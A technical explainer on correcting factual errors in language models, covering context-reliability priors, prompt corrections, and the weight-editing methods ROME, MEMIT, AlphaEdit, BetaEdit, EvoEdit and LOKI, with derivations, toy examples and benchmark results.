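*Don't Pick a Winner* argues that neither a fixed instruction to follow the context nor a fixed instruction to use the model's own knowledge can be right everywhere. Suppose a system scores +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If it always repeats the context, it averages 0.8 where 90% of contexts are right and −0.4 where 30% are. If it always uses its own knowledge and is right 60% of the time, it averages 0.2 in both settings. A system that knows how often its contexts are right can choose the better rule for each setting, and so do at least as well as either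 rule everywhere.

The paper therefore proposes that the user state this share, π, as a prior. A small trained classifier first estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, on the assumption that 25% of contexts are reliable. The system then adjusts every answer that came from the context:

log odds (adjusted) = log odds (estimated) + log odds of π − log odds of 0.25

Suppose the context's answer starts with a probability of 0.40. The adjusted probability is 0.86 if the user sets π to 0.75, and 0.18 if the user sets it to 0.10. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability exceeds 0.5 and otherwise declines to answer. On a test set where one context in four was right, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B, measured as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The best existing method scored 29.4.

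False beliefs are a weak point of this design. It judges what the model knows partly by how many of six runs produce the same statement, assuming that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it guesses. But a firm false belief would also appear in all six runs. On a set of housing law questions that the model by itself got wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 and ordinary prompting scored 11.4. Setting π to 0.99 raised the system's score to 8.8. Someone who has checked a correction has good reason to set π that high. In an ordinary prompt, stating that the source is reliable is roughly equivalent.

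### Two versions of one correction

For the false belief about Marie Curie, a bare correction would be:

> The first Nobel Prize in physics went to Wilhelm Röntgen.

A fuller one could add a source, a date and a reason:

> Who received the first Nobel Prize in physics? Wilhelm Röntgen did. According to the Nobel Foundation's list of laureates, checked on 7 October 2026, he was the only physics laureate in 1901, the first year of the prizes.

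| Part of the fuller version | Evidence that it helps | Main weakness of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States the question | Shepard: use rose from 44% to over 90% | mostly one small model, and outdated text instead of a false belief |
| Names a source | appeals to authority persuade models; KScope's credibility information helped with false beliefs | KScope combined the source with a stronger instruction |
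| Gives a date | KScope included publication dates for its medical questions | no separate test of the date |
| Gives a reason | no direct evidence in these studies | a reason may add support, but it also adds length |
| Leaves out Marie Curie | models kept a wrong answer more often when the text repeated it | some of that effect may be simple copying |

The bare version is better to try first. A single plain sentence changed nearly every answer in the IKE experiment, and current models followed one about as often in Jeripity Venkata's tests. The bare version also names its subject, unlike a note containing only "Correction: Wilhelm Röntgen", which resembles the least effective form in Shepard's comparison. The fuller version is for false beliefs that the bare one fails to correct.

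Either version needs a check on neighbouring questions, such as who won the first Nobel Prize in chemistry, because a bare fact can change answers it should not affect. To test whether the truth of the correction matters, one can run the same text with Röntgen replaced by Hendrik Lorentz, a 1902 laureate. If the model accepts Lorentz just as often, its agreement about Röntgen is no evidence that the correction is true.

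## How does ROME rewrite a fact in the weights?

A correction that has to last beyond a single prompt calls for model editing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the best-known editing methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes one fact by altering one matrix, which takes about two seconds in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

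### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in its input. The vectors pass through a series of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, and a feed-forward network adds the result of a calculation on that token's vector alone.

The feed-forward calculation uses two matrices. The first expands the vector, typically to four times its length, and a simple function then dampens the negative entries to produce the key. The second matrix, W, turns the key into the value, a vector of the original length.

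This view comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which conjectured that each entry of the expanded vector responds to a pattern in the text and has its own value, which represents words likely to follow. Meng and colleagues instead treat W as a single memory in which every key-value pair is spread over the whole matrix, an idea from the 1970s. Both versions describe the same calculation, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the 2020 version.

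ROME takes the key at the last token of the subject's name. The model processes text from left to right, so this key can't depend on the words that come after the name. "Marie Curie was born in" and "Marie Curie won" give her name the same key, and the layer returns the same value for both. Editing one fact about Curie therefore replaces the value used for every question about her.

### Causal tracing

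To find which layers matter for recalling a fact, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers record all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" as these enter the model, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
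3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject raised that probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points at layer 15, where the effect was largest. The researchers then separately restored the feed-forward and attention outputs at that token. Feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and attention outputs only 1.6. The researchers had to restore ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring either output in just one layer had almost no effect.

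Attention mattered more in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later moves this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. This account doesn't fit every fact. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, and chose to edit layer 18, near the centre of the feed-forward effect.

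### The edit, step by step

1. Compute the key. The model reads the subject's name after several short random texts, and ROME averages the vectors that enter W at the name's last token. This makes the key less dependent on what comes before the name.
2. Find a new value. ROME leaves the weights alone for now and treats the layer's output at that token as an adjustable vector. In at most 20 steps, it adjusts the vector to make the model give the new answer with high probability. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Marie Curie is a", so that she remains a scientist.
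3. Change W so that the key returns the new value, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| W, W′ | the matrix before and after the edit |
| k | the subject's key, from step 1 |
| v | the new value, from step 2 |
| Wk | the old value, which the matrix returned for this key before the edit |
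| C | KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the existing keys; it describes which directions keys commonly take |
| Λ | the gap between the new and old values, scaled so that the edited key returns exactly v |
| ᵀ, ⁻¹ | the transpose, which turns a column into a row, and the inverse of a matrix |

Nobody has a list of all the keys a model learned in training, so ROME estimates C from the keys of 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

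The derivation assumes that training has already found the W that maps the existing keys K to their values V with the smallest total squared error, which implies WC = VKᵀ. Minimising the same error under the condition W′k = v gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the formula. The condition W′k = v then determines Λ. The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column multiplied by a row. It is the smallest change in that it disturbs the existing pairs least, although another change might contain smaller numbers.

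### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each, and that W and C are both the identity matrix, so every key returns itself. The edit should make the key (1, 0) return (0, 1). The gap v − Wk is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the denominator is 1. Writing each matrix row by row:

W′ = [1 0; 0 1] + [−1 0; 1 0] = [0 0; 1 1]

| Key | Value before | Value after |
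| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a related subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The unrelated key is at a right angle to the edited one, so its value doesn't change. The mixed key overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, and its value therefore moves by 0.6 times the gap. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the general rule. For any other key x, the edit shifts the value by

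(kᵀC⁻¹x / kᵀC⁻¹k) × (v − Wk)

The first factor is the overlap between the two keys, after C adjusts for directions common among keys. Hu and colleagues found overlaps in every layer of all the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama models they examined. Most were close to zero, and they were smaller in larger models.

C determines which keys the edit protects. Suppose the existing keys are one copy of (1, 0), one of (0, 1) and nine of (0.6, 0.8). The same edit now moves the value of the common mixed key only to about (0.51, 0.89). But it also moves the value of (0, 1), which the first version left unchanged, to about (0.64, 0.36). With only two dimensions, the edit can't protect both. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so an edit can avoid far more keys, but a model also has far more facts to protect.

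### Does it matter whether the old answer was wrong or missing?

ROME uses the same formula for a false belief and a knowledge gap. This is an inference from the algebra, and the ROME paper doesn't test it. The old answer enters the formula only through the old value, Wk. A layer returns some value for every key, even when the model knows nothing about the subject, and ROME replaces that value in the same way, with no separate step for deleting a wrong answer.

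The size of v − Wk could still differ between a false belief and a knowledge gap. The side effects on other keys are proportional to v − Wk, so if a false belief needs a value further from the old one, correcting it will disturb other facts more. There is some reason to expect this. In step 2, ROME stops early once its measure of error drops to 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the new answer if the penalty is zero. In the three-answer example used earlier for Bayes' rule, the right answer started with a much lower probability for the firm false belief than for the knowledge gap, so the search would have to raise it by more.

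But the correct date for an unknown birthday starts with an even lower probability, even though the model is missing that fact rather than wrong about it. A larger change in probability also doesn't necessarily require a longer vector. So we can't tell from the algebra whether overwriting a fact takes a larger edit than adding one.

### The original results

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact test set to evaluate ROME, and the in-context editing experiments also used it. The scores below are the percentages of cases in which the model gave the desired answer a higher probability than the competing one. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should give "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris" for the tower, but still favor "Paris" for the Louvre.

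| Model and method | New answer wins, original wording | New answer wins, reworded | Neighbouring fact keeps its answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22 | 25 | 78 |
| GPT-2 XL, ordinary training on the new fact | 100 | 88 | 40 |
| GPT-2 XL, the same with a limit on weight changes | 99 | 49 | 70 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100 | 96 | 75 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16 | 19 | 83 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 100 | 99 | 79 |

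In 2022, this combination of generalisation and locality was new. The other methods either failed on rewordings or spread the new answer to neighbouring subjects. IKE, an in-context method, later came close to ROME's scores on GPT-J without changing any weights.

An answer can beat its rival in the table's scores with a probability of only 2% against 1%, so the average margins are more informative. In the edited GPT-2 XL, the new answer led by 98 percentage points with the original wording but by 63 with rewordings. For neighbouring facts, the right answer led by 5 points before the edit and 4 after it, so even the unedited model often gave the two answers similar probabilities.

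Text that the model generates freely shows more of an edit's effects. After an edit that gave Pierre Curie's field as medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had affected related statements, but the model made up the details. After an edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one continuation described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift". One would expect this kind of damage when many facts about a subject share one value, and the penalty in step 2 doesn't always prevent it.

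ROME's edits also work in only one direction. If an edit teaches a model that the first Nobel Prize in physics went to Wilhelm Röntgen, the model needs a second edit, with Röntgen's key, to learn what he won.

CounterFact replaces true facts with false ones, so it doesn't test corrections. A second test, zsRE, used 10,000 true facts. GPT-2 XL answered 22% of them correctly before editing and 99.8% after a ROME edit. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24%, but Meng and colleagues warn that facts chosen at random rarely reveal damage. The test also doesn't separate questions where the model guessed from those where it held a false belief. Later work, covered below, tests edits on errors that models make.

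### How MEMIT edits thousands of facts

Repeated ROME edits soon damage a model. In GPT-J, ROME performed well for up to 10 edits in a row but was getting worse at 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts together and spreads the change over several layers.

Within each layer, MEMIT looks for a compromise between new and existing facts. It adds this matrix to W:

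Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the gaps between their new and old values. Like C, C₀ is an estimate of the existing keys, but it is multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect them. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force each key to return exactly the new value. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity matrix, the key (1, 0) would return (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the new one.

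For GPT-J, causal tracing suggested editing layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the vector that would produce the new answer if it appeared at the subject's last token after layer 8. It then changes the six layers in order. The change to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the desired one, the change to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, where the change is meant to close the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after changing each layer, because the change affects the keys of every later layer. If one change closes less of the gap than planned, the remainder is spread over the later layers. Using several layers keeps the change to each matrix small, which should do less damage.

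After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 99% of cases with the original wording and 89% with a rewording, and neighbouring facts kept their answers in 74%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures, which is chance level. Ordinary training also reached 99% with the original wording, but it made the model's free text extremely repetitive. On 10,000 true facts from zsRE, MEMIT raised accuracy from 26% to 97%. For a handful of edits, ROME worked better than MEMIT on reworded prompts, probably because it stores the new value exactly.

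Meng and colleagues reported that the 10,000 edits took over seven hours, though their code processed the facts one at a time and could have run in parallel. Preparation takes additional time. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) reported in *LOKI* that collecting the key statistics for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes roughly 56 hours on one graphics card. Each new model needs its own statistics. AlphaEdit, which adds a null-space projection to protect existing facts, also requires these statistics.

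### Does tracing find the right layer?

ROME and MEMIT both choose their layers by causal tracing, on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model recalls it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited each one at several layers, and compared the tracing effect at each layer with the success of the edit there. They measured success by how much the edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

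Tracing effects and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, stronger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts also seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet the edits worked.

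Tracing added so little partly because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. This can't be the whole explanation, because they got the same result with other measures of success, including rewordings and neighbouring facts. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location ought to help most. Across all their variants and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success.

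Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. This fits the ROME paper's conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. The original evidence still partly holds, since it concerned averages over many facts, and edits do work best on average at the last token of the subject. If edits do override other layers, an edit to a false belief may outweigh the wrong answer in those layers without removing it.

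*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proposes a mechanism for the mismatch. Some directions in a model's internal activity hardly vary in normal use but strongly affect the output when the activity is changed along them. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small sentences in which it had to choose between two names. They then replaced the activity of one feed-forward layer with its activity on a matching sentence with the names reversed, which didn't weaken the model's preference for the right name. Replacing the activity only along one carefully chosen direction removed 47% of that preference, measured in log odds. A rank-one edit might likewise activate a dormant route to the new answer in a layer that normally plays little part in recalling the fact.

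A successful edit is weak evidence about where a model stores a fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made a model more truthful by editing 16 attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) that seemed to encode truthfulness. The best edits to 16 randomly chosen heads were often just as effective. Their experiment concerns truthfulness in general, so it supports the point about single facts only by analogy.

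More recent studies mostly agree with Hase and colleagues, though results vary between models. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes tracing as hard to justify given how much computation it takes.

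The alternative is to try the edit at many layers and keep the best, as the study of diffusion models did. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) had also tested ROME layer by layer in Mamba, a model with a different design from GPT. Eskandar and colleagues choose the layers separately for each fact, using a statistical measure that requires a single run of the model.

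## Does AlphaEdit protect the facts it is not meant to change?

ROME and MEMIT are designed to limit damage to other facts, but they can't rule it out. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is meant to prevent it by allowing only changes to a weight matrix that leave its output for existing keys unchanged. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the existing keys leave some directions completely unused, which isn't true in real models.

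### Directions that other facts leave free

W is the matrix that turns keys into values. If every existing key had a zero in its first position, the first column of W would never affect their values, so an edit could change that column freely. The null space of a set of keys is the collection of all such unused directions. A direction is unused if it is at a right angle to every key, even if it combines several positions in the vector.

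AlphaEdit looks for these directions and confines the edit to them.

1. Sample the keys to preserve. The model processes 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, and their keys become the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. Find the directions that these keys leave almost unused. The matrix K₀K₀ᵀ has the same null space as the keys but is much smaller. Its eigenvectors are directions at right angles to one another, and each one's eigenvalue measures how much the sampled keys use it. AlphaEdit treats a direction as free if its eigenvalue is no more than 0.01.
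3. Build the projection matrix P = ÛÛᵀ, where the columns of Û are the free directions. Multiplying a key by P keeps the part of it that lies in free directions and removes the rest.
4. Find the best update of the form ΔP, which responds only to the free part of a key.

The last step minimises the sum of three terms:

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

The first term makes the new keys K₁ return their new values V₁. The second keeps the values from earlier edits, whose keys are Kₚ, and the third keeps the update small. There is no term for the 100,000 preserved keys because, if PK₀ = 0, then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ for any Δ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

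ΔP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I) = RK₁ᵀP

where R = V₁ − WK₁ is the gap between the new and old values and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket gives the update:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

In the same notation, MEMIT's update for a series of edits is RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹. AlphaEdit changes this in two ways, by inserting P and replacing K₀K₀ᵀ with I. P doesn't depend on the new facts, so it can be calculated once and reused for all later edits.

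### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose W is the identity matrix, the key to preserve is (0, 1), and the edit should make the key (0.6, 0.8) return (1.6, 0.8) instead of itself, a change of (1, 0). The only direction orthogonal to the preserved key is (1, 0), so P sets the second number of any key to zero. For simplicity, the example omits the term that limits the size of the update.

The smallest unprojected update adds the rows [0.6 0.8; 0 0] to W. Multiplying it by P leaves [0.6 0; 0 0], which closes only 36% of the gap, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. AlphaEdit therefore solves for a new update, [1.67 0; 0 0], which closes the whole gap using only the first column.

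| Key | Value before | After the unprojected update | After the projected update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.6, 0.8), edited | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.6, 0.8) | (1.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1), preserved | (0, 1) | (0.8, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0), not in the sample | (1, 0) | (1.6, 0) | (2.67, 0) |

The projected update leaves the preserved key alone, but it is 1.67 times as large as the unprojected one. For a key of length 1, this factor is 1 divided by the length of the key's free part, so a free part of length 0.1 would require an update ten times as large. The extra size can do harm when a key lies in the free direction but was not in the sample. The last row of the table shows that such a key now moves by 1.67 instead of 0.6.

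The size term in the full method penalizes such large updates. If it had a weight of 1 in this example, the update would close only about a quarter of the gap. Its effect in a real model depends on how long the keys are.

### The original results

Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits, 100 at a time, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. The percentages below measure the same things as those in the table of ROME's results.

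| Model and method | New answer wins, original wording | New answer wins, reworded | Neighbouring fact keeps its answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
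| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

AlphaEdit did best on every measure, with by far the largest improvement on Llama 3. But it still didn't protect all the facts it was not meant to change. On Llama 3, the score for neighbouring facts fell by almost 22 percentage points. The proof covers only the sampled keys. A neighbouring subject's key may be outside the sample and overlap with an edited key in the free directions, like the key in the last row of the worked example.

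AlphaEdit did better on broader tests. On the true facts in zsRE, it raised Llama 3's accuracy from 37% to 94%, while accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at about 32%. On six general tests, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, Llama 3 kept its original scores after 3,000 edits. With the other editing methods, its scores were approaching zero after 2,000 edits. Fang and colleagues also recorded the model's internal vectors on 1,000 factual prompts and found that editing hardly changed the distribution of those vectors.

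### Why the guarantee leaks

The sample contains 100,000 keys, far more than a key has dimensions, so the keys collectively use every direction at least slightly. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that the true null space therefore usually contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit gets its free directions only by treating small eigenvalues as zero.

We can show the effect in the worked example by replacing the preserved key with two keys, (0.05, 1) and (−0.05, 1). The first direction now has an eigenvalue of 0.005, which is below the cutoff of 0.01, so AlphaEdit still treats it as free. The same projected update changes the value of the first key by 0.05 × 1.67, or about 8% of the gap. Twelve such updates would move that value as far as the edit was meant to move its target.

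Liu and colleagues measured this leakage as the total change in the layer's response to the preserved keys. Across 2,000 edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's. One likely reason is that confining an edit to fewer directions tends to make the update larger. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, give an upper limit for the leakage that is proportional to the size of the update.

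Exact protection would not be a solution, though, because a method that keeps the values of all preserved keys exactly can't change anything if those keys use every direction. It would also protect errors. If Marie Curie's key were in the Wikipedia sample, an exact method would have to keep the value behind the false belief that she won the first physics prize. AlphaEdit can correct such an error only because its protection is approximate.

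Later processing can also easily break the guarantee. Sugawara and Okada split 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten editors, each using AlphaEdit, and merged the results with an existing method. Compared with making all the edits in one place, edit success fell from 97% to 80% and the score for neighbouring facts fell from 64% to 60%. The merging method multiplies each update by another matrix after the projection, which can turn part of the update back towards the preserved keys. Simple averaging would have kept the updates in the free directions.

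### What the reproducibility study found

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the main experiments with the published code. For 2,000 edits to the original three models, their scores for edit success, rewording and neighbouring facts were within about two points of the originals.

The repeat did not reproduce the original paper's scores for freely generated text. The paper had reported high fluency, which measures how varied the words are, and high consistency, which measures how well the text fits the new fact. In the repeat, fluency was 8–15% lower and consistency was lower by a factor of about 3 to 15. Part of the problem was probably in the code, since the unedited models also scored badly. Suresh and Hariharan suspected a function that mishandles prompts of different lengths. Replacing it seemed to fix the text of the unedited models, but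 the edited ones still wrote incoherently. They couldn't establish whether the cause was another fault in the code or the editing itself. An edited model may therefore rank the right answer first and still fail to write coherently about it.

Suresh and Hariharan also tried five newer models. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, where 99.8% of the edits succeeded and the score for neighbouring facts fell only from 84% to 80%. It also worked on two small Llama 3.2 models, but their scores for neighbouring facts fell by 21 to 25 points. On Gemma-2-2B, 45% of the edits succeeded, which is below chance for a choice between two answers. They suggest that a normalisation step after Gemma's feed-forward network rescales the edit, although they didn't test this directly. Phi-3 scored close to chance both before and after editing. The unedited model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" similar probabilities where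 only one was right, so the test may not have measured its answers properly, and we can conclude little about AlphaEdit from this result.

The original paper had stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000, and the share of successful edits changed as follows.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
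| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Oddly, all four models fall to chance at 5,000 edits, and GPT-J then recovers almost completely. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real, but the drop also needs an explanation. Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit still succeeded on 96% of edits to GPT-J at 5,000 and 83% at 10,000, even though they counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the most probable of all. Sugawara and Okada reported 97% for GPT-2 XL, also at 5,000 edits. The two GPT models may therefore have collapsed at 5,000 edits because of that particular run or the way it grouped the edits.

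The evidence for a collapse is much stronger for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Liu and colleagues found that none of 5,000 edits succeeded by their stricter measure, and Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, reported a 67% success rate at 10,000 edits, close to the 69% in the table. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, it also became much worse at distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones that only sound unsafe.

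When AlphaEdit starts to fail depends on batch size as well as the number of edits. Making 2,000 edits in batches of 100 changes the matrix 20 times, while making them one at a time changes it 2,000 times. When Lyu and colleagues edited Llama 3 one fact at a time, accuracy on the first 100 edits had dropped by 53% by the time they reached 2,000. AlphaEdit's term for protecting earlier edits didn't prevent this loss.

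### Does the projection do the work?

AlphaEdit changes two parts of MEMIT's formula, so its better scores don't show that the projection is responsible. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, separated the two changes on Llama 3. They first examined the projection matrix P and found it was almost the identity matrix. Only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the cutoff, so the projection left nearly all of each update unchanged.

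They then switched off the projection and kept everything else the same. Across most of the settings they tried, the scores for edit success, rewording and neighbouring facts were almost identical with and without it. But when they raised the weight on the size term from 0.00001 to 10, the model went from collapsing to scoring well on all three measures. In these experiments, AlphaEdit's stability came mostly from keeping the updates small.

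Yang and colleagues tried a stricter projection, lowering the cutoff so that P removed more directions. Neighbouring facts were safer, but fewer edits succeeded. One reason, as in the toy example, is that removing more directions shrinks the free part of a key, which the edit needs to work.

A near-identity projection would also explain the large leakage, since P protects only the few directions it removes. However, the ablation covers only one model, and Yang and colleagues had a competing method to promote. Liu and colleagues provide some independent support. They added a term for earlier edits to MEMIT and applied 5,000 single edits to Llama 3. MEMIT succeeded on 87% and AlphaEdit on none. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit succeeded on 96% and MEMIT on 75%, so which formula works better depends on the model.

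Yang and colleagues' own method, FisherEdit, drops the projection and refines the size term to penalise changes more heavily for weights that strongly affect the model's predictions. It estimates each weight's effect from 1,000 exam questions. On Llama 3, the gains over AlphaEdit were modest, at 2.4 points for neighbouring facts and less than one point on the other two measures. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score on reworded questions rose by 7 points.

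### Three ways to repair it

BetaEdit, Liu and colleagues' method, keeps the projection but restores the penalty for disturbing preserved keys, which AlphaEdit had dropped as unnecessary. It also recalculates P after every 1,000 edits, so that the directions used by earlier edits no longer count as free to change. After 10,000 single edits to Llama 3, BetaEdit succeeded on 73%, and the model scored 57 on MMLU, compared with about 60 after 300 edits. Removing either change reduced edit success to zero. On GPT-J, the two changes made much less difference.

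BetaEdit kept the model working, but it protected neighbouring facts less well. By Liu and colleagues' strict measure, the unedited Llama 3 correctly answered 21.8% of the questions about these facts, while the edited model answered 10.2%, less than half as many.

It also relies on each edit having a different subject. Two corrections about Marie Curie share the same key, so the term that protects the first makes the second harder to apply. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They showed a similar problem by attaching edits to the prompt's last word, which many prompts share, instead of the subject's name. Edit success on Llama 3 was then only 55% after 300 edits.

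EvoEdit updates the projection after every batch. Lyu and colleagues find which free directions the latest keys use and subtract them from P:

P(new) = P(old) − QQᵀ

EvoEdit removes the directions given by the columns of Q, so later updates leave earlier edits alone without a separate term for them. With 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, 98% of EvoEdit's edits succeeded and it scored 64% on neighbouring facts, compared with 67% and 52% for AlphaEdit. After 2,000 single edits, accuracy on the first 100 had dropped by only 2%. But EvoEdit starts from the same approximate null space as AlphaEdit, so it mainly protects earlier edits and does less to reduce leakage into what the model knew before.

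LOKI, which Eskandar and colleagues designed to choose layers separately for each fact, does not use the Wikipedia sample. It uses the null space of W, the directions that the matrix currently maps to zero. Such directions must exist because keys are longer than values. If keys are four times as long, the null space contains at least three quarters of the dimensions of key space. Eskandar and colleagues argue that it should include the directions that no key used during training, since training changes W only along the keys it processes.

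That argument doesn't work in reverse, because W may output zero for a direction that keys use. Suppose W multiplies the first number of every key by zero, and a preserved key is (0.6, 0.8). An update in the first direction makes the output depend on the 0.6, so the preserved value changes. LOKI therefore has no strict guarantee either, but the two null spaces overlapped more than expected by chance in the layers Eskandar and colleagues checked.

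After 1,000 single zsRE edits, Llama 3 kept 88% of its unrelated answers with LOKI's projection, 49% without it, and 65% with AlphaEdit. The benefit of LOKI's projection doesn't contradict the FisherEdit result, because LOKI's projection excludes about a quarter of all directions in a typical layer, while AlphaEdit's default excludes a few dozen. On longer corrections, made to a set of passages with hallucinated content, LOKI scored 85% for unrelated answers after 600 edits and AlphaEdit scored 5%.

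### Does the model run out of free directions?

In the two-dimensional example, one preserved key and one edited key use up both directions, so no direction is left for a second edit that must not affect either of them. The same limit applies to larger matrices. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 numbers, so 6,400 edits with independent keys would fill the space even if training had left every direction free. Updates would have to grow well before that point, because the free part of each new key would shrink.

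EvoEdit runs into this limit directly because it removes directions from P and never restores them. AlphaEdit keeps its free directions, but Lyu and colleagues note that the term for earlier edits grows with every batch, leaving less freedom for new edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that a full null space might explain the drop they saw at 5,000 edits.

That explanation is doubtful for Llama 3. If AlphaEdit had run out of room at 5,000 edits, EvoEdit should have failed too, because it reserves more directions, yet it still worked at 10,000 edits. Llama 3's keys have 14,336 numbers, so even 10,000 independent keys would fit. Leakage and the accumulated size of the updates are more likely causes. BetaEdit's success rate on Llama 3 did fall steadily, from 97% at 300 edits to 89% at 5,000 and 73% at 10,000. This could be a sign of crowding, but leakage would produce the same pattern.

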